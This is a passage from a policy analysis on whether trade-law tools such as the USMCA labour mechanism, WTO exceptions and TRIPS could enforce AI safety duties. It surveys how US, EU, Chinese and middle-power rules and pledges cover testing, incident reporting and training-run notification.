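Without a panel, the first three steps take at most 85 days.

The first case concerned a General Motors plant in Silao. In April 2021, Mexican officials stopped a vote there on the workers' contract after finding signs of ballot tampering. The United States requested a review on 12 May. Workers voted again under observation in August and rejected the contract. The following February they elected an independent union, which negotiated a pay rise of 8.5%. The new vote came a little over three months after the American request, which is less time than many WTO complainants need to get a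 panel appointed.

By early 2025 the United States had used the mechanism more than thirty times, always against workplaces in Mexico. The mechanism is fast mainly when the host government cooperates. Most completed cases ended with an agreed remedy, such as a new election, back pay or the return of dismissed workers, and few went to a panel. The first panel case, over the San Martín mine, took about eight months, and the panel decided that it had no jurisdiction because the labour conflict had begun in 2007.

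Mexico had reasons to cooperate, since it had passed a major labour reform in 2019 and was already setting up new courts and a new body to register unions. The American cases often pushed it to enforce a law it had chosen to adopt, which makes it hard to credit the mechanism alone for the results. The procedure is also far from equal, because Mexico can bring a case about an American workplace only if the workplace is already under an enforced order from the American labour board.

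### An AI version

No government has proposed quite this procedure for AI developers, so this adaptation is an inference. Suppose an employee or outside evaluator petitions the Japanese government, saying that a French model has no signed test record. Japan would have 30 days to examine the petition and would then ask France to review the developer. France would have 45 days to produce the record or order a test, and the two governments would then have 10 days to agree on a remedy. If they disagreed, a panel including a technical expert would examine the records at the company. The final penalty would be to bar the model from Japan until it had been properly tested.

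If Japan withheld access only from the untested model, careful French developers would keep their customers. That would be fairer than a tariff on French wine or the IAIO plan's ban on every AI product from an uncertified country. It would also mean that nobody had to measure lost trade or put a price on the danger.

Japan would need a substitute for the delay at customs, since an online service doesn't pass through a port. It could require large foreign developers to deposit a bond before they sell there, and keep the bond frozen during the review. Public agencies could also hold back payments.

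Evidence would be harder to obtain than at Silao, where thousands of workers saw firsthand how their union behaved. Perhaps a dozen people at a developer would know about a stolen model. The procedure would therefore suit duty (b), outside testing before release, better than duty (a), incident reporting. It would work for duty (c), notification of large training runs, only if chip or power records raised a credible suspicion during the run. Barring a model from the market would have little effect on a company that used it only internally, unless the penalty covered the company's other products.

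A small country would have less leverage over an AI developer than the United States has over Mexican factories, many of which depend on American buyers. If Jordan barred a leading model, the developer might leave the market rather than comply. Several countries could reduce this risk by sharing one procedure and applying the penalty together, although each would then have to trust the first country's reading of the evidence.

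### How long the rules and the models last

Slow institutions can manage patent rules because the subject of those rules changes slowly. WTO members have amended TRIPS only once since 1994, to make the 2003 waiver on exports of generic medicines permanent. They agreed on the text in 2005, but it took until January 2017 for two-thirds of them to accept it. The delay mattered to patients, but the twenty-year patent term remained meaningful throughout.

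AI developers replace their leading models within months. The European Union began DS611 in February 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the award came 41 months later. A developer that replaces its best model every four months would go through about ten models in that time. By then, a ruling on the first model would have little practical effect, though it could still settle a legal question that mattered.

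If France never passed a testing law, or its regulator never applied it, every new French model would be affected, so a case would still be worth winning after a four-year dispute procedure. The same procedure has dealt reasonably well with missing or defective patent laws. A complaint about a single release needs an answer in weeks, and the 85-day labour procedure comes much closer to that.

Acting quickly can penalize a developer that followed the rules. Suppose Japan suspended a French model for the full 85 days and then found that the developer had done the test properly. If the model had only four months before its successor arrived, the developer would have lost about 70% of its time to sell the model in Japan. Governments could also use suspensions to protect their own developers. An agreement could discourage this by allowing a suspension only when the signed test record was missing,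 and by making the complaining state pay compensation if the record turned out to exist.

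## Would trade law allow such demands?

If Japan suspended a French AI model, France could complain to the WTO. Refusing a foreign product restricts trade, and WTO members have promised to limit such restrictions. Members of an AI agreement could accept in advance that certain suspensions were lawful, but states outside it would not be bound by that and could still bring a case. No WTO ruling deals with an AI safety rule, so applying the law to AI means inferring from disputes about shrimp, gambling and palm oil.

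### Is a model a good or a service?

The GATT covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. A robot with a model inside it is a good. A chatbot that runs on a computer in France and answers a customer in Osaka looks more like a service. A file of model weights that the customer downloads is harder to classify, because software on a disc counts as a good, but WTO members have never agreed whether the same software is a good or a service when it is delivered over the internet.

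| Subject | Goods | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and quotas on imports | GATT Article XI forbids nearly all of them | GATS Article XVI forbids them in sectors the member has promised to open |
| Favouring one foreign country over another | Article I forbids it | Article II forbids it, apart from exemptions that members listed |
| Favouring domestic suppliers | Article III forbids it | Article XVII forbids it in promised sectors, unless the member listed a limit |
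| Technical requirements | Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade | Article VI, which is much looser |
| General exceptions | Article XX | Article XIV |
| Security exceptions | Article XXI | Article XIV *bis* |

A government therefore has more freedom to restrict services, since several of the rules apply only where it made a promise. Many of those promises date from the 1990s and do not mention AI, but they may cover it anyway. In a 2009 ruling that Trager and colleagues cite, the Appellate Body held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings extended to music sent over the internet. In Antigua's gambling case, the Appellate Body treated an American ban on online betting as a quota of zero, although the United States said it had never meant to open that market. A country that has promised to open its market for computer services might therefore have to admit AI services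 too.

### Refusing a model because of what its developer did

Suppose Japan requires an outside test for every new model, Japanese or foreign, and a French model hasn't had one. Even if the model counts as a good, the ban on import restrictions may not apply, because under a note to Article III a domestic rule is still a domestic rule when officials enforce it at the border. Japan would then mainly have to show that it treated French models no worse than similar Japanese or American ones.

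This argument works best when the rule concerns the product itself. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (De Stefano, 2026) uses cement to illustrate the difficulty with rules about how a product is made. Swiss and Indian cement have the same properties and uses, so trade law would treat them as "like" products even if one factory emitted far more carbon dioxide. A government that treats them differently must justify doing so under one of the treaty's exceptions.

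A customer likewise cannot tell from a model's answers whether its developer concealed a theft or failed to report a training run. If Japan refused a model because its developer had breached duty (a) or (c), Japan would probably have to rely on an exception. Duty (b), outside testing before release, is easier to defend as a rule about the product, because a test examines how the model behaves.

The strict IAIO plan would depend on the exceptions even more, because Japan would admit a model from a certified country and refuse a similar one from an uncertified country. Article I forbids that kind of preference unless an exception applies.

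### Technical standards

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets governments set requirements for goods, for example to protect health or national security, if they restrict trade no more than necessary. It would apply to the robot but not the chatbot. Governments already notify the committee that runs the agreement about their AI rules, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024).

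Where a relevant international standard exists, governments should normally base their requirements on it. A safety rule that follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. By August 2024, the joint AI committee of the two main standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had published 31 standards and was preparing 36 more. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could write standards for this purpose.

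But standards set by a small founding group might not count as international. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international because new countries could join the body that set it only by invitation. The IAIO would probably have to let every WTO member take part in setting standards, which could worry governments that fear leaks.

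### The general exceptions

Article XX of the GATT and Article XIV of the GATS permit measures necessary to protect human life or health. The GATS also allows measures to maintain public order, if the threat to a fundamental interest of society is serious enough. In a legal appendix, Trager and colleagues conclude that controls on AI imports and exports are, on their face, compatible with trade law. They expect the controls to face a four-part "necessity test", which would apply to Japan's suspension as follows.

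1. *How important is the aim?* Preventing deaths from an AI-assisted attack would count for a great deal.
2. *How much does the measure contribute to it?* Japan would not have to prove that it had stopped an attack. In a dispute over Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body accepted that the results of some measures appear only with time. But Japan would need evidence that the required test could find dangerous abilities.
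3. *How much trade does it restrict?* Suspending one untested model restricts far less trade than excluding every AI product from France.
4. *Was a less restrictive alternative reasonably available?* France would have to propose one, such as letting Japan test the model itself. Japan could reply that it lacked the staff or the access to do so.

Trager and colleagues think that AI risks are serious enough to satisfy the first part, and that the controls would probably pass overall if they followed agreed international standards and actually reduced the risk. That seems reasonable for controls that respond to a missing test. It is less convincing for controls based on a threshold of training compute, which may let a dangerous model through and catch a harmless one.

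A measure that passes the necessity test can still fail under the opening words of both articles, which forbid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in similar conditions. Governments have often lost disputes over this requirement, though the appendix mentions it only briefly.

The closest precedent is an American law that admitted shrimp only from countries certified as protecting sea turtles, chiefly by requiring nets from which turtles can escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the law's purpose but not the way the United States applied it. American officials had required every country to adopt essentially the American programme, had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected, and had turned away shrimp caught with the right nets if it came from an uncertified country. The United States then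 agreed to accept different programmes that were about as effective, and tried seriously to negotiate a turtle agreement. The Appellate Body upheld the revised system in 2001.

A system that certifies countries can therefore be lawful, but the IAIO would have to accept laws that differed from its model if they achieved a comparable result. It would also be safer to give careful developers a way to gain access even if their governments had no certificate, because the 1998 ruling counts directly against a plan that excludes them.

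The European Union has since lost two cases in a similar way, brought by Malaysia and Indonesia after it restricted biofuel made from palm oil because of the crop's effect on the climate. De Stefano recounts that the panels, in 2024 and 2025, accepted the environmental aims but found that the Union had failed to review its data in time and had designed its certification procedure badly. EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) records that the European Parliament objected to the amended rules that month. A compute threshold that nobody had revised for several years would invite the same complaint about late review.

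WTO members can also waive the rules. The Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop diamonds from financing wars, requires its participants to trade rough diamonds only with one another, much as certified states would with AI. WTO members granted it a waiver in 2003. An AI waiver would remove most of the legal doubt, but members normally decide by consensus, so one large state with an AI industry could block it.

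### Europe's carbon charge as a test

A pending case over the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) should show more clearly how far a government may go in regulating foreign production. CBAM makes importers of goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser pay for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them, less any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Imports should then bear the same carbon costs as European goods. Two identical steel bars can incur different charges if making one emitted more carbon dioxide than making the other.

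Russia asked for consultations in May 2025, and the Union declined. The WTO set up a panel on 25 September 2026, after Russia's second request (EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026)). Thailand and 17 other members have reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026).

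Russia says that the charge creates significant barriers to trade. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia brings WTO claims against CBAM and other countries express serious concerns*, Russia objects to the method of calculating emissions and the requirements for certification and verification, among other parts. It also objects to the Union's "default values" for calculating emissions, which vary with the country of origin and which it calls arbitrary. In a separate claim, Russia argues that the free emission permits some European industries receive are an export subsidy, because the Union considers a sector's trade with other countries when deciding who gets them (Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*).

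De Stefano, who wrote before the panel existed, thinks the charge breaches the rules against discrimination. For example, it exempts goods from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, which take part in the European carbon market or have linked their own to it. But De Stefano expects the environmental exceptions to justify the charge, and considers the calculation of emissions its most doubtful part.

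That part matters most for AI as well, because a default value replaces evidence about a particular factory in the same way that a presumption that a test did not take place unless there is a signed record would replace evidence about a particular developer. If the panel accepts default values, the presumption will be easier to defend. If it rejects them because they depend on the country of origin, negotiators could still base the presumption on each developer's own records.

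An AI rule in Japan would be easier to justify than the European Union's carbon charge in one respect, because it would protect people in Japan from a model sold there, while the charge concerns emissions on another continent. But the rule would also keep the product out altogether, which is harder to justify than making importers pay.

The Union told the WTO in July that it had suspended its trade obligations towards Russia to protect its "essential security interests" during the war in Ukraine. It has since said it will take part in the proceedings and is confident that the charge is lawful. If it still relied on the security exception and won, the panel might say little about rules based on production. At the pace of recent panels, the report would arrive between late 2027 and late 2029.

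### How far the security exception reaches

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but the action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The GATS and TRIPS contain nearly the same words. Trager and colleagues cite this exception in their appendix as further support for AI trade controls, but they do not examine there whether such controls would meet any of these conditions.

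Governments avoided a ruling on the security exception for about seventy years. Then Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail shipments to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. From January 2016, Russia let such goods through only by way of Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, and it banned some completely. Russia argued that each state alone decides when its security requires such measures, and that the panel had no power to examine the matter. The United States also thought a panel could not judge the claim.

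The panel rejected this in its 2019 report, which is reprinted at length in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025). A panel can decide for itself whether an emergency exists. In the treaty, "emergency" means armed conflict or something close to it, such as acute tension or general instability around a state, but not ordinary political or economic quarrels. The panel found support in the talks of 1947, when an American delegate warned that a looser exception "would permit anything under the sun". Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine after 2014 were clearly an emergency and its measures had a plausible connection to it.

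A panel examined that connection in a TRIPS case the following year. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar in June 2017, and a pirate channel called beoutQ was showing sports broadcasts that belonged to the Qatari company beIN. The panel accepted that there was an emergency. It excused Saudi measures that kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, because they were part of a wider policy of ending contact with Qataris. It did not excuse the failure to prosecute beoutQ, because that failure had no plausible link to Saudi security and also harmed rights holders from other countries. Saudi Arabia appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, and the two governments later dropped the case.

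These rulings make the security exception a poor basis for ordinary AI safety rules. Japan and France are not in a crisis, and a general fear that AI may become dangerous is not an emergency in international relations. In 2022, panels refused to treat a worldwide glut of steel as an emergency that could excuse American tariffs. The exception might cover rules on a model that an army uses, or on a stolen model that a hostile state is already using in attacks. For other AI safety rules, the general exceptions offer a better defence.

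Powerful states may not accept these limits. The United States appealed the steel rulings and maintains that no panel can review its security decisions. China complained in December 2022 about American controls on chip exports, but the case has not reached a panel. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) describes the legality of those controls as "a surprisingly close call". Some newer agreements leave out the three categories. The USMCA's security clause, for instance, covers any measures a party considers necessary.

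Article XXI(a) is less well known but poses a larger danger to an AI agreement. It lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, and the three categories do not limit this right. TRIPS has the same paragraph in Article 73, where it does little harm because the evidence in most patent disputes is a published law. If an AI agreement copied it, France could refuse to give a panel the records of a test, or even to confirm that a large training run had taken place. Negotiators could reduce the problem by listing a few facts that no party may withhold, such as the date of a test and the name of the evaluator, while letting governments protect the results.

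### Source-code clauses

Trade agreements may also prevent governments from demanding information from companies. Article 19.16 of the USMCA forbids a party from requiring access to the source code (the text programmers write) of software "owned by a person of another Party", or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. An earlier version in the Trans-Pacific Partnership covered only mass-market software and excluded software for critical infrastructure.

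Companies wanted such clauses because they feared governments would pass their code to local competitors. In late 2014, China's banking regulator issued rules requiring suppliers of banking technology to hand over source code. Foreign companies protested, and China suspended the rules the next year. A company whose code leaks cannot make it secret again and may never be able to prove who copied it.

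Regulators need access to software because it can hide misconduct. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road, but investigators had to examine the software to explain it. In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting source-code rules in the WTO's talks on digital trade, partly to leave room for regulating large technology companies.

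The second paragraph of the USMCA's source code article lets a regulator or court obtain code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. That would clearly cover an inquiry into a suspected breach, but it might not cover a rule that every developer must submit code before every release. A regulator could call each review a specific examination, while a company could answer that a demand made of every developer is not specific.

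The clause would obstruct the three example duties much less than its reputation suggests, judging by how its wording applies to each.

- Duty (a) requires a published safety framework and incident reports, neither of which is source code.
- Duty (b) requires access to a model, but many tests need only its answers. A deeper examination might need the weights, but these come from training and are not text that programmers write. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps", which does not describe them well either. A company could still argue that the weights do the work of code, and a new agreement should settle the point. Test records are not code.
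- Duty (c) requires the size of a training run, which a developer can report without showing the program that carried it out.

The clause also protects only foreign companies. Under an agreement modeled on TRIPS, each state would regulate the developers in its own territory, so the United States could demand code from an American developer without breaching the USMCA. The clause becomes an obstacle when Canada or Mexico wants to examine the same developer's code. Countries without frontier developers lose the most from these clauses because they have to rely on what the host country's regulator tells them.

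### Trade secrets under TRIPS

TRIPS protects confidential business information. Under Article 39, a company must be able to stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing its information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a leading closed model meet all three conditions. Internal test results may meet them too, if they would help a competitor.

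Article 39 still allows a regulator to ask for the information. It is aimed at dishonest competitors, and an official who collects test records under a published law is not competing with anyone. The position would change if the official passed the records to a domestic developer.

The article also contains the rule on test data that later trade agreements expanded into data exclusivity. The rule covers only medicines and farm chemicals that contain new chemical substances, so it does not apply to AI test data. Under it, governments may disclose the data only where this is necessary to protect the public, or where they have made sure that competitors cannot exploit the data. An AI agreement could still adopt the same rule for test records, so that a regulator could warn the public about a dangerous ability without publishing the method that revealed it.

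Negotiators should be careful about going further and giving AI developers exclusive rights over safety findings, like those drug companies gained over trial data. A company that learned how to detect a dangerous behaviour might then keep the method from rivals whose models had the same fault.

### What existing AI clauses require

Few trade agreements deal with AI directly. Da Fonseca Azevedo counted five as of October 2024, four digital economy agreements and one free trade agreement. They include Singapore's agreements with Australia, with the United Kingdom, and with Chile and New Zealand. Most of their AI clauses encourage governments to cooperate on frameworks for safe and ethical use. The agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore is the broadest and also mentions technical standards, algorithmic transparency and joint testing. Clauses that encourage cooperation do not oblige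 developers to run tests or report incidents.

Much larger counts exist, but they use a much wider definition. *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a 2025 paper by Sisto and van der Marel from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, identifies 537 "AI-related" provisions in 137 agreements, including promises not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, rules on personal data, and source-code clauses. About 60% of the provisions are binding. These are most common among provisions on customs duties, intellectual property and data protection, while provisions on newer subjects such as data sharing and AI itself are more often voluntary.

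Sisto and van der Marel then asked whether the provisions increased trade. They compared trade between pairs of countries from 1995 to 2020, in sectors where a relatively large share of European firms used AI, and controlled for each country's total trade and for lasting ties between the two. Agreements with more extensive binding provisions were associated with about 13.2% more trade, and those with more extensive voluntary provisions with about 11.8% more. The evidence is fairly weak, because both results passed only a lenient statistical test and lost significance when the researchers allowed for delayed effects.

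The study measured trade, not safety, so it is not evidence that voluntary safety clauses would work nearly as well as binding ones. Companies that want to sell abroad will often follow common standards voluntarily because they benefit from them, but a developer that could save money by skipping a safety test has no such reason to run it. The trade data also end before ChatGPT's release, so they provide little evidence about frontier developers.

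The rules on personal data may be a better starting point for an AI agreement than the AI clauses. Article 19.8 of the USMCA requires each party to have a legal framework to protect the personal information of digital trade users. Each government promises its trading partners to pass a law that companies must obey, as it does under TRIPS. But the article leaves the content of that law largely to each country. A similar duty on AI testing would have to specify at least which models need a test, who may conduct it and what record the evaluator must keep.

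## Would the states that host the leading developers agree?

Trade law might let Japan refuse an untested model, but the companies that train the most capable models are in the United States and China. An agreement modelled on TRIPS would therefore need those two governments to bind their own firms. The states that demanded TRIPS had the largest markets, and most of the states that had to change their laws wanted access to those markets. An AI agreement would require the most from the world's two largest economies, which have the most power to refuse.

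### Who could press whom

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places, including the European Union, that matter as markets or regional rule-makers but host no frontier developer. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that line, so the French developer in the earlier examples has no real counterpart yet. Each middle power has to govern models from "companies it cannot license or tax".

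These governments have some leverage. Their citizens and companies buy a lot of AI, and some of their firms supply things the developers depend on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory.

But the United States can retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American technology companies. American pressure under Special 301 helped spread patent rules, but similar pressure would now discourage countries from imposing AI duties on American firms.

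### The United States: pledges and state laws

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the commitment's four points as layers.

- The companies adopt internal controls, including measures to stop models from hacking into other systems.
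- Staff inside each company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- Independent auditors assess the models.
- An independent committee of the board reviews the company's progress.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

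The text originally gave no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company should form a monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

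These audits could produce the kind of signed record that duty (b), outside testing before release, would need. But no company has promised to hold back a model until its auditor finishes. In the Cato Institute article *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the pledge as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions open.

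Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force. Trump has also talked of a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. In December several developers also signed ten principles drafted by a British foundation, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. All of these pledges are voluntary.

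State law is stricter. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, that requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

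SB 53 covers most of duty (a), publication and incident reporting, but it has gaps. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. If a Californian company's weights were stolen and nobody had yet been hurt, as with the invented French developer, the company could stay silent. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found other gaps, including no duty to report near misses. It also found that California and the European Union define the relevant harms differently, so even a treaty limited to incident reports would have to define an incident.

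California cannot bind the rest of the country or sign a treaty, so a promise to foreign governments would have to come from the federal government. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse. Duball quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that an earlier congressional task force's proposals have been "rendered obsolete". Congress has also tried to override state AI laws. If it succeeded without replacing them, the United States would have fewer binding duties to offer in a negotiation than it has now.

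### Europe: duties with fines attached

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the market-access model because it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

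Under the Act's timetable, these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

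Schwab and colleagues report an objection from Anton Leicht, who writes about middle powers and AI. Leicht thinks repeated delays have weakened the Act and that its enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The delays have mostly affected the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than its duties on general-purpose models. But Leicht is right that the hard test is still to come. A large fine on an American developer would probably provoke the American government, and the Commission has to decide whether the fine is worth that reaction.

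### China: checks before release, mostly of content

Chinese law already requires something like duty (b) for some models. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. The official standard for these assessments lists 31 risks. Most concern the model's output, such as content that undermines the state, discriminates against a group or infringes someone's rights.

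China has officials and procedures for examining models before the public can use them, which the American federal government largely lacks. But these officials look mainly for different dangers from those in most frontier safety frameworks, and the rules exempt models not offered to the Chinese public. A Chinese government framework from September 2025 discusses weapons and the loss of human control, but it is nonbinding guidance.

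The existing laws and pledges cover the three example duties as follows.

| Duty | Joint Commitment | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Publication and incident reporting | Companies announce a timetable for controls | Both required of the largest developers | Incident reports to the Commission's AI Office | General rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents |
| (b) Outside testing before release | External auditor, but no link to release | Developer discloses whether outsiders tested the model | Developer must test; a voluntary code calls for outside evaluators in many cases | Assessment and filing before a public launch |
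| (c) Notification of large training runs | None | None | Required above 10²⁵ operations | None |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or withdrawal of the model | Fines or suspension of the service |

China presents itself internationally as a supporter of shared rules. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation. General calls for cooperation commit a government to very little. China's willingness to let foreigners examine its test records or data centres would better indicate what it would accept.

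### What the two governments have agreed

Both governments nevertheless held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, even as Trump publicly rejected new guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

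After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but does not explain what they are.

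The incident channel is the most useful of these steps for a future agreement, since it amounts to duty (a) between governments. But each government can share only what it knows, so if an American developer conceals a theft, the US government has nothing to pass on to China. The channel would work better if both countries first required their developers to report incidents, and promising to do that would be a much smaller commitment for either side than accepting inspections.

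### Twenty middle powers

The governments with the most reason to demand safety duties have written few of them into law. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions' provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the European Union required developers to have their models evaluated.

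The binding rules these states do have usually apply to companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, which existing regulators already supervise. Prohibitions concern what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Under a prohibition on use, a regulator may have to wait for someone to misuse a model before acting. Several countries have set up bodies that can evaluate models, but almost none can act on what they find.

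A government that demands a test abroad without requiring one at home would also have a weak case under trade law, which tends to disfavor rules that single out foreigners. The hypothetical example of Japan suspending a French model assumed a Japanese testing law that does not exist. Middle powers could pass such laws without the consent of Washington or Beijing, and Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of their domestic gaps before any international agreement. Some may move quickly. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample.

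### Chips as leverage

Washington already uses trade as leverage over AI developers, mainly through chips. In mid-November 2026, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, which had let them use advanced chips without importing them. Later that week, Bessent said this remote access had been curtailed, according to AsiaOne.

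A developer needs large numbers of advanced chips to train a leading model, so the controls give Washington some leverage over Chinese companies. But they don't offer an exchange like the one in TRIPS, under which a country that introduced medicine patents could join the WTO and gain trade rights. The controls depend on who the customer is, not on how carefully it handles its models, so a Chinese developer that let outsiders test every model would still face the same licence rules. Bessent says the best chip it can buy under those rules is Nvidia's second-tier H200.

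American officials describe this policy as a security measure. Bessent argues that American laboratories' technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, told the Hudson Institute that "our security is inseparable from our technological edge". Slowing a rival's developers may well reduce some dangers, including cyberattacks, but it does not make either country's developers test their models. The wish to stay ahead also gives American developers a reason to hurry.

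Helberg also leads Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. It grew from seven countries in December 2025 to 25 signatories by August 2026, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). On 15 November, ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure, and proposed five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security. The declaration creates no new trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It does not name China, but EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) describes the aim as protecting technology from risks involving China. The EconoTimes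 article relies on an early report that counted nine governments.

The published accounts of the declaration mention no requirement for developers to test models or report incidents. In a related statement in June, nearly three dozen countries committed themselves to policies that favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). By August the State Department had prepared a letter telling these countries to choose between the American coalition and China's rival framework (*U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026)). A member that wanted to impose strict duties on American developers might wonder whether it would keep its place in the coalition.

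Parts of Pax Silica could still serve a safety agreement. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes an American plan for a system in Panama that would verify sensitive cargo with cryptographic records. If such a system reliably tracked advanced chips, it could help build the registry needed for duty (c), notification of large training runs. The link to duty (c) is an inference, and the plan's funding is unclear.

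The effect on trust is easier to see. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the supply chain in the name of security. An angry newspaper article doesn't show what Chinese negotiators would accept, and the two presidents reached their understanding on military AI only days after the new chip rule. But if the same coalition later asked to inspect Chinese data centres for safety, China would have good reason to suspect that the inspectors were also looking for ways to slow it down.

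The United States could offer China more chips in return for duties that the United States could check. That would be closer to the TRIPS bargain than anything either government has proposed. Members of Congress who want tighter chip controls would probably object, because China could also use the chips for weapons. The offer may also lose value over time. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own chips, although he thinks they are many years behind.

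### When market access stops being enough

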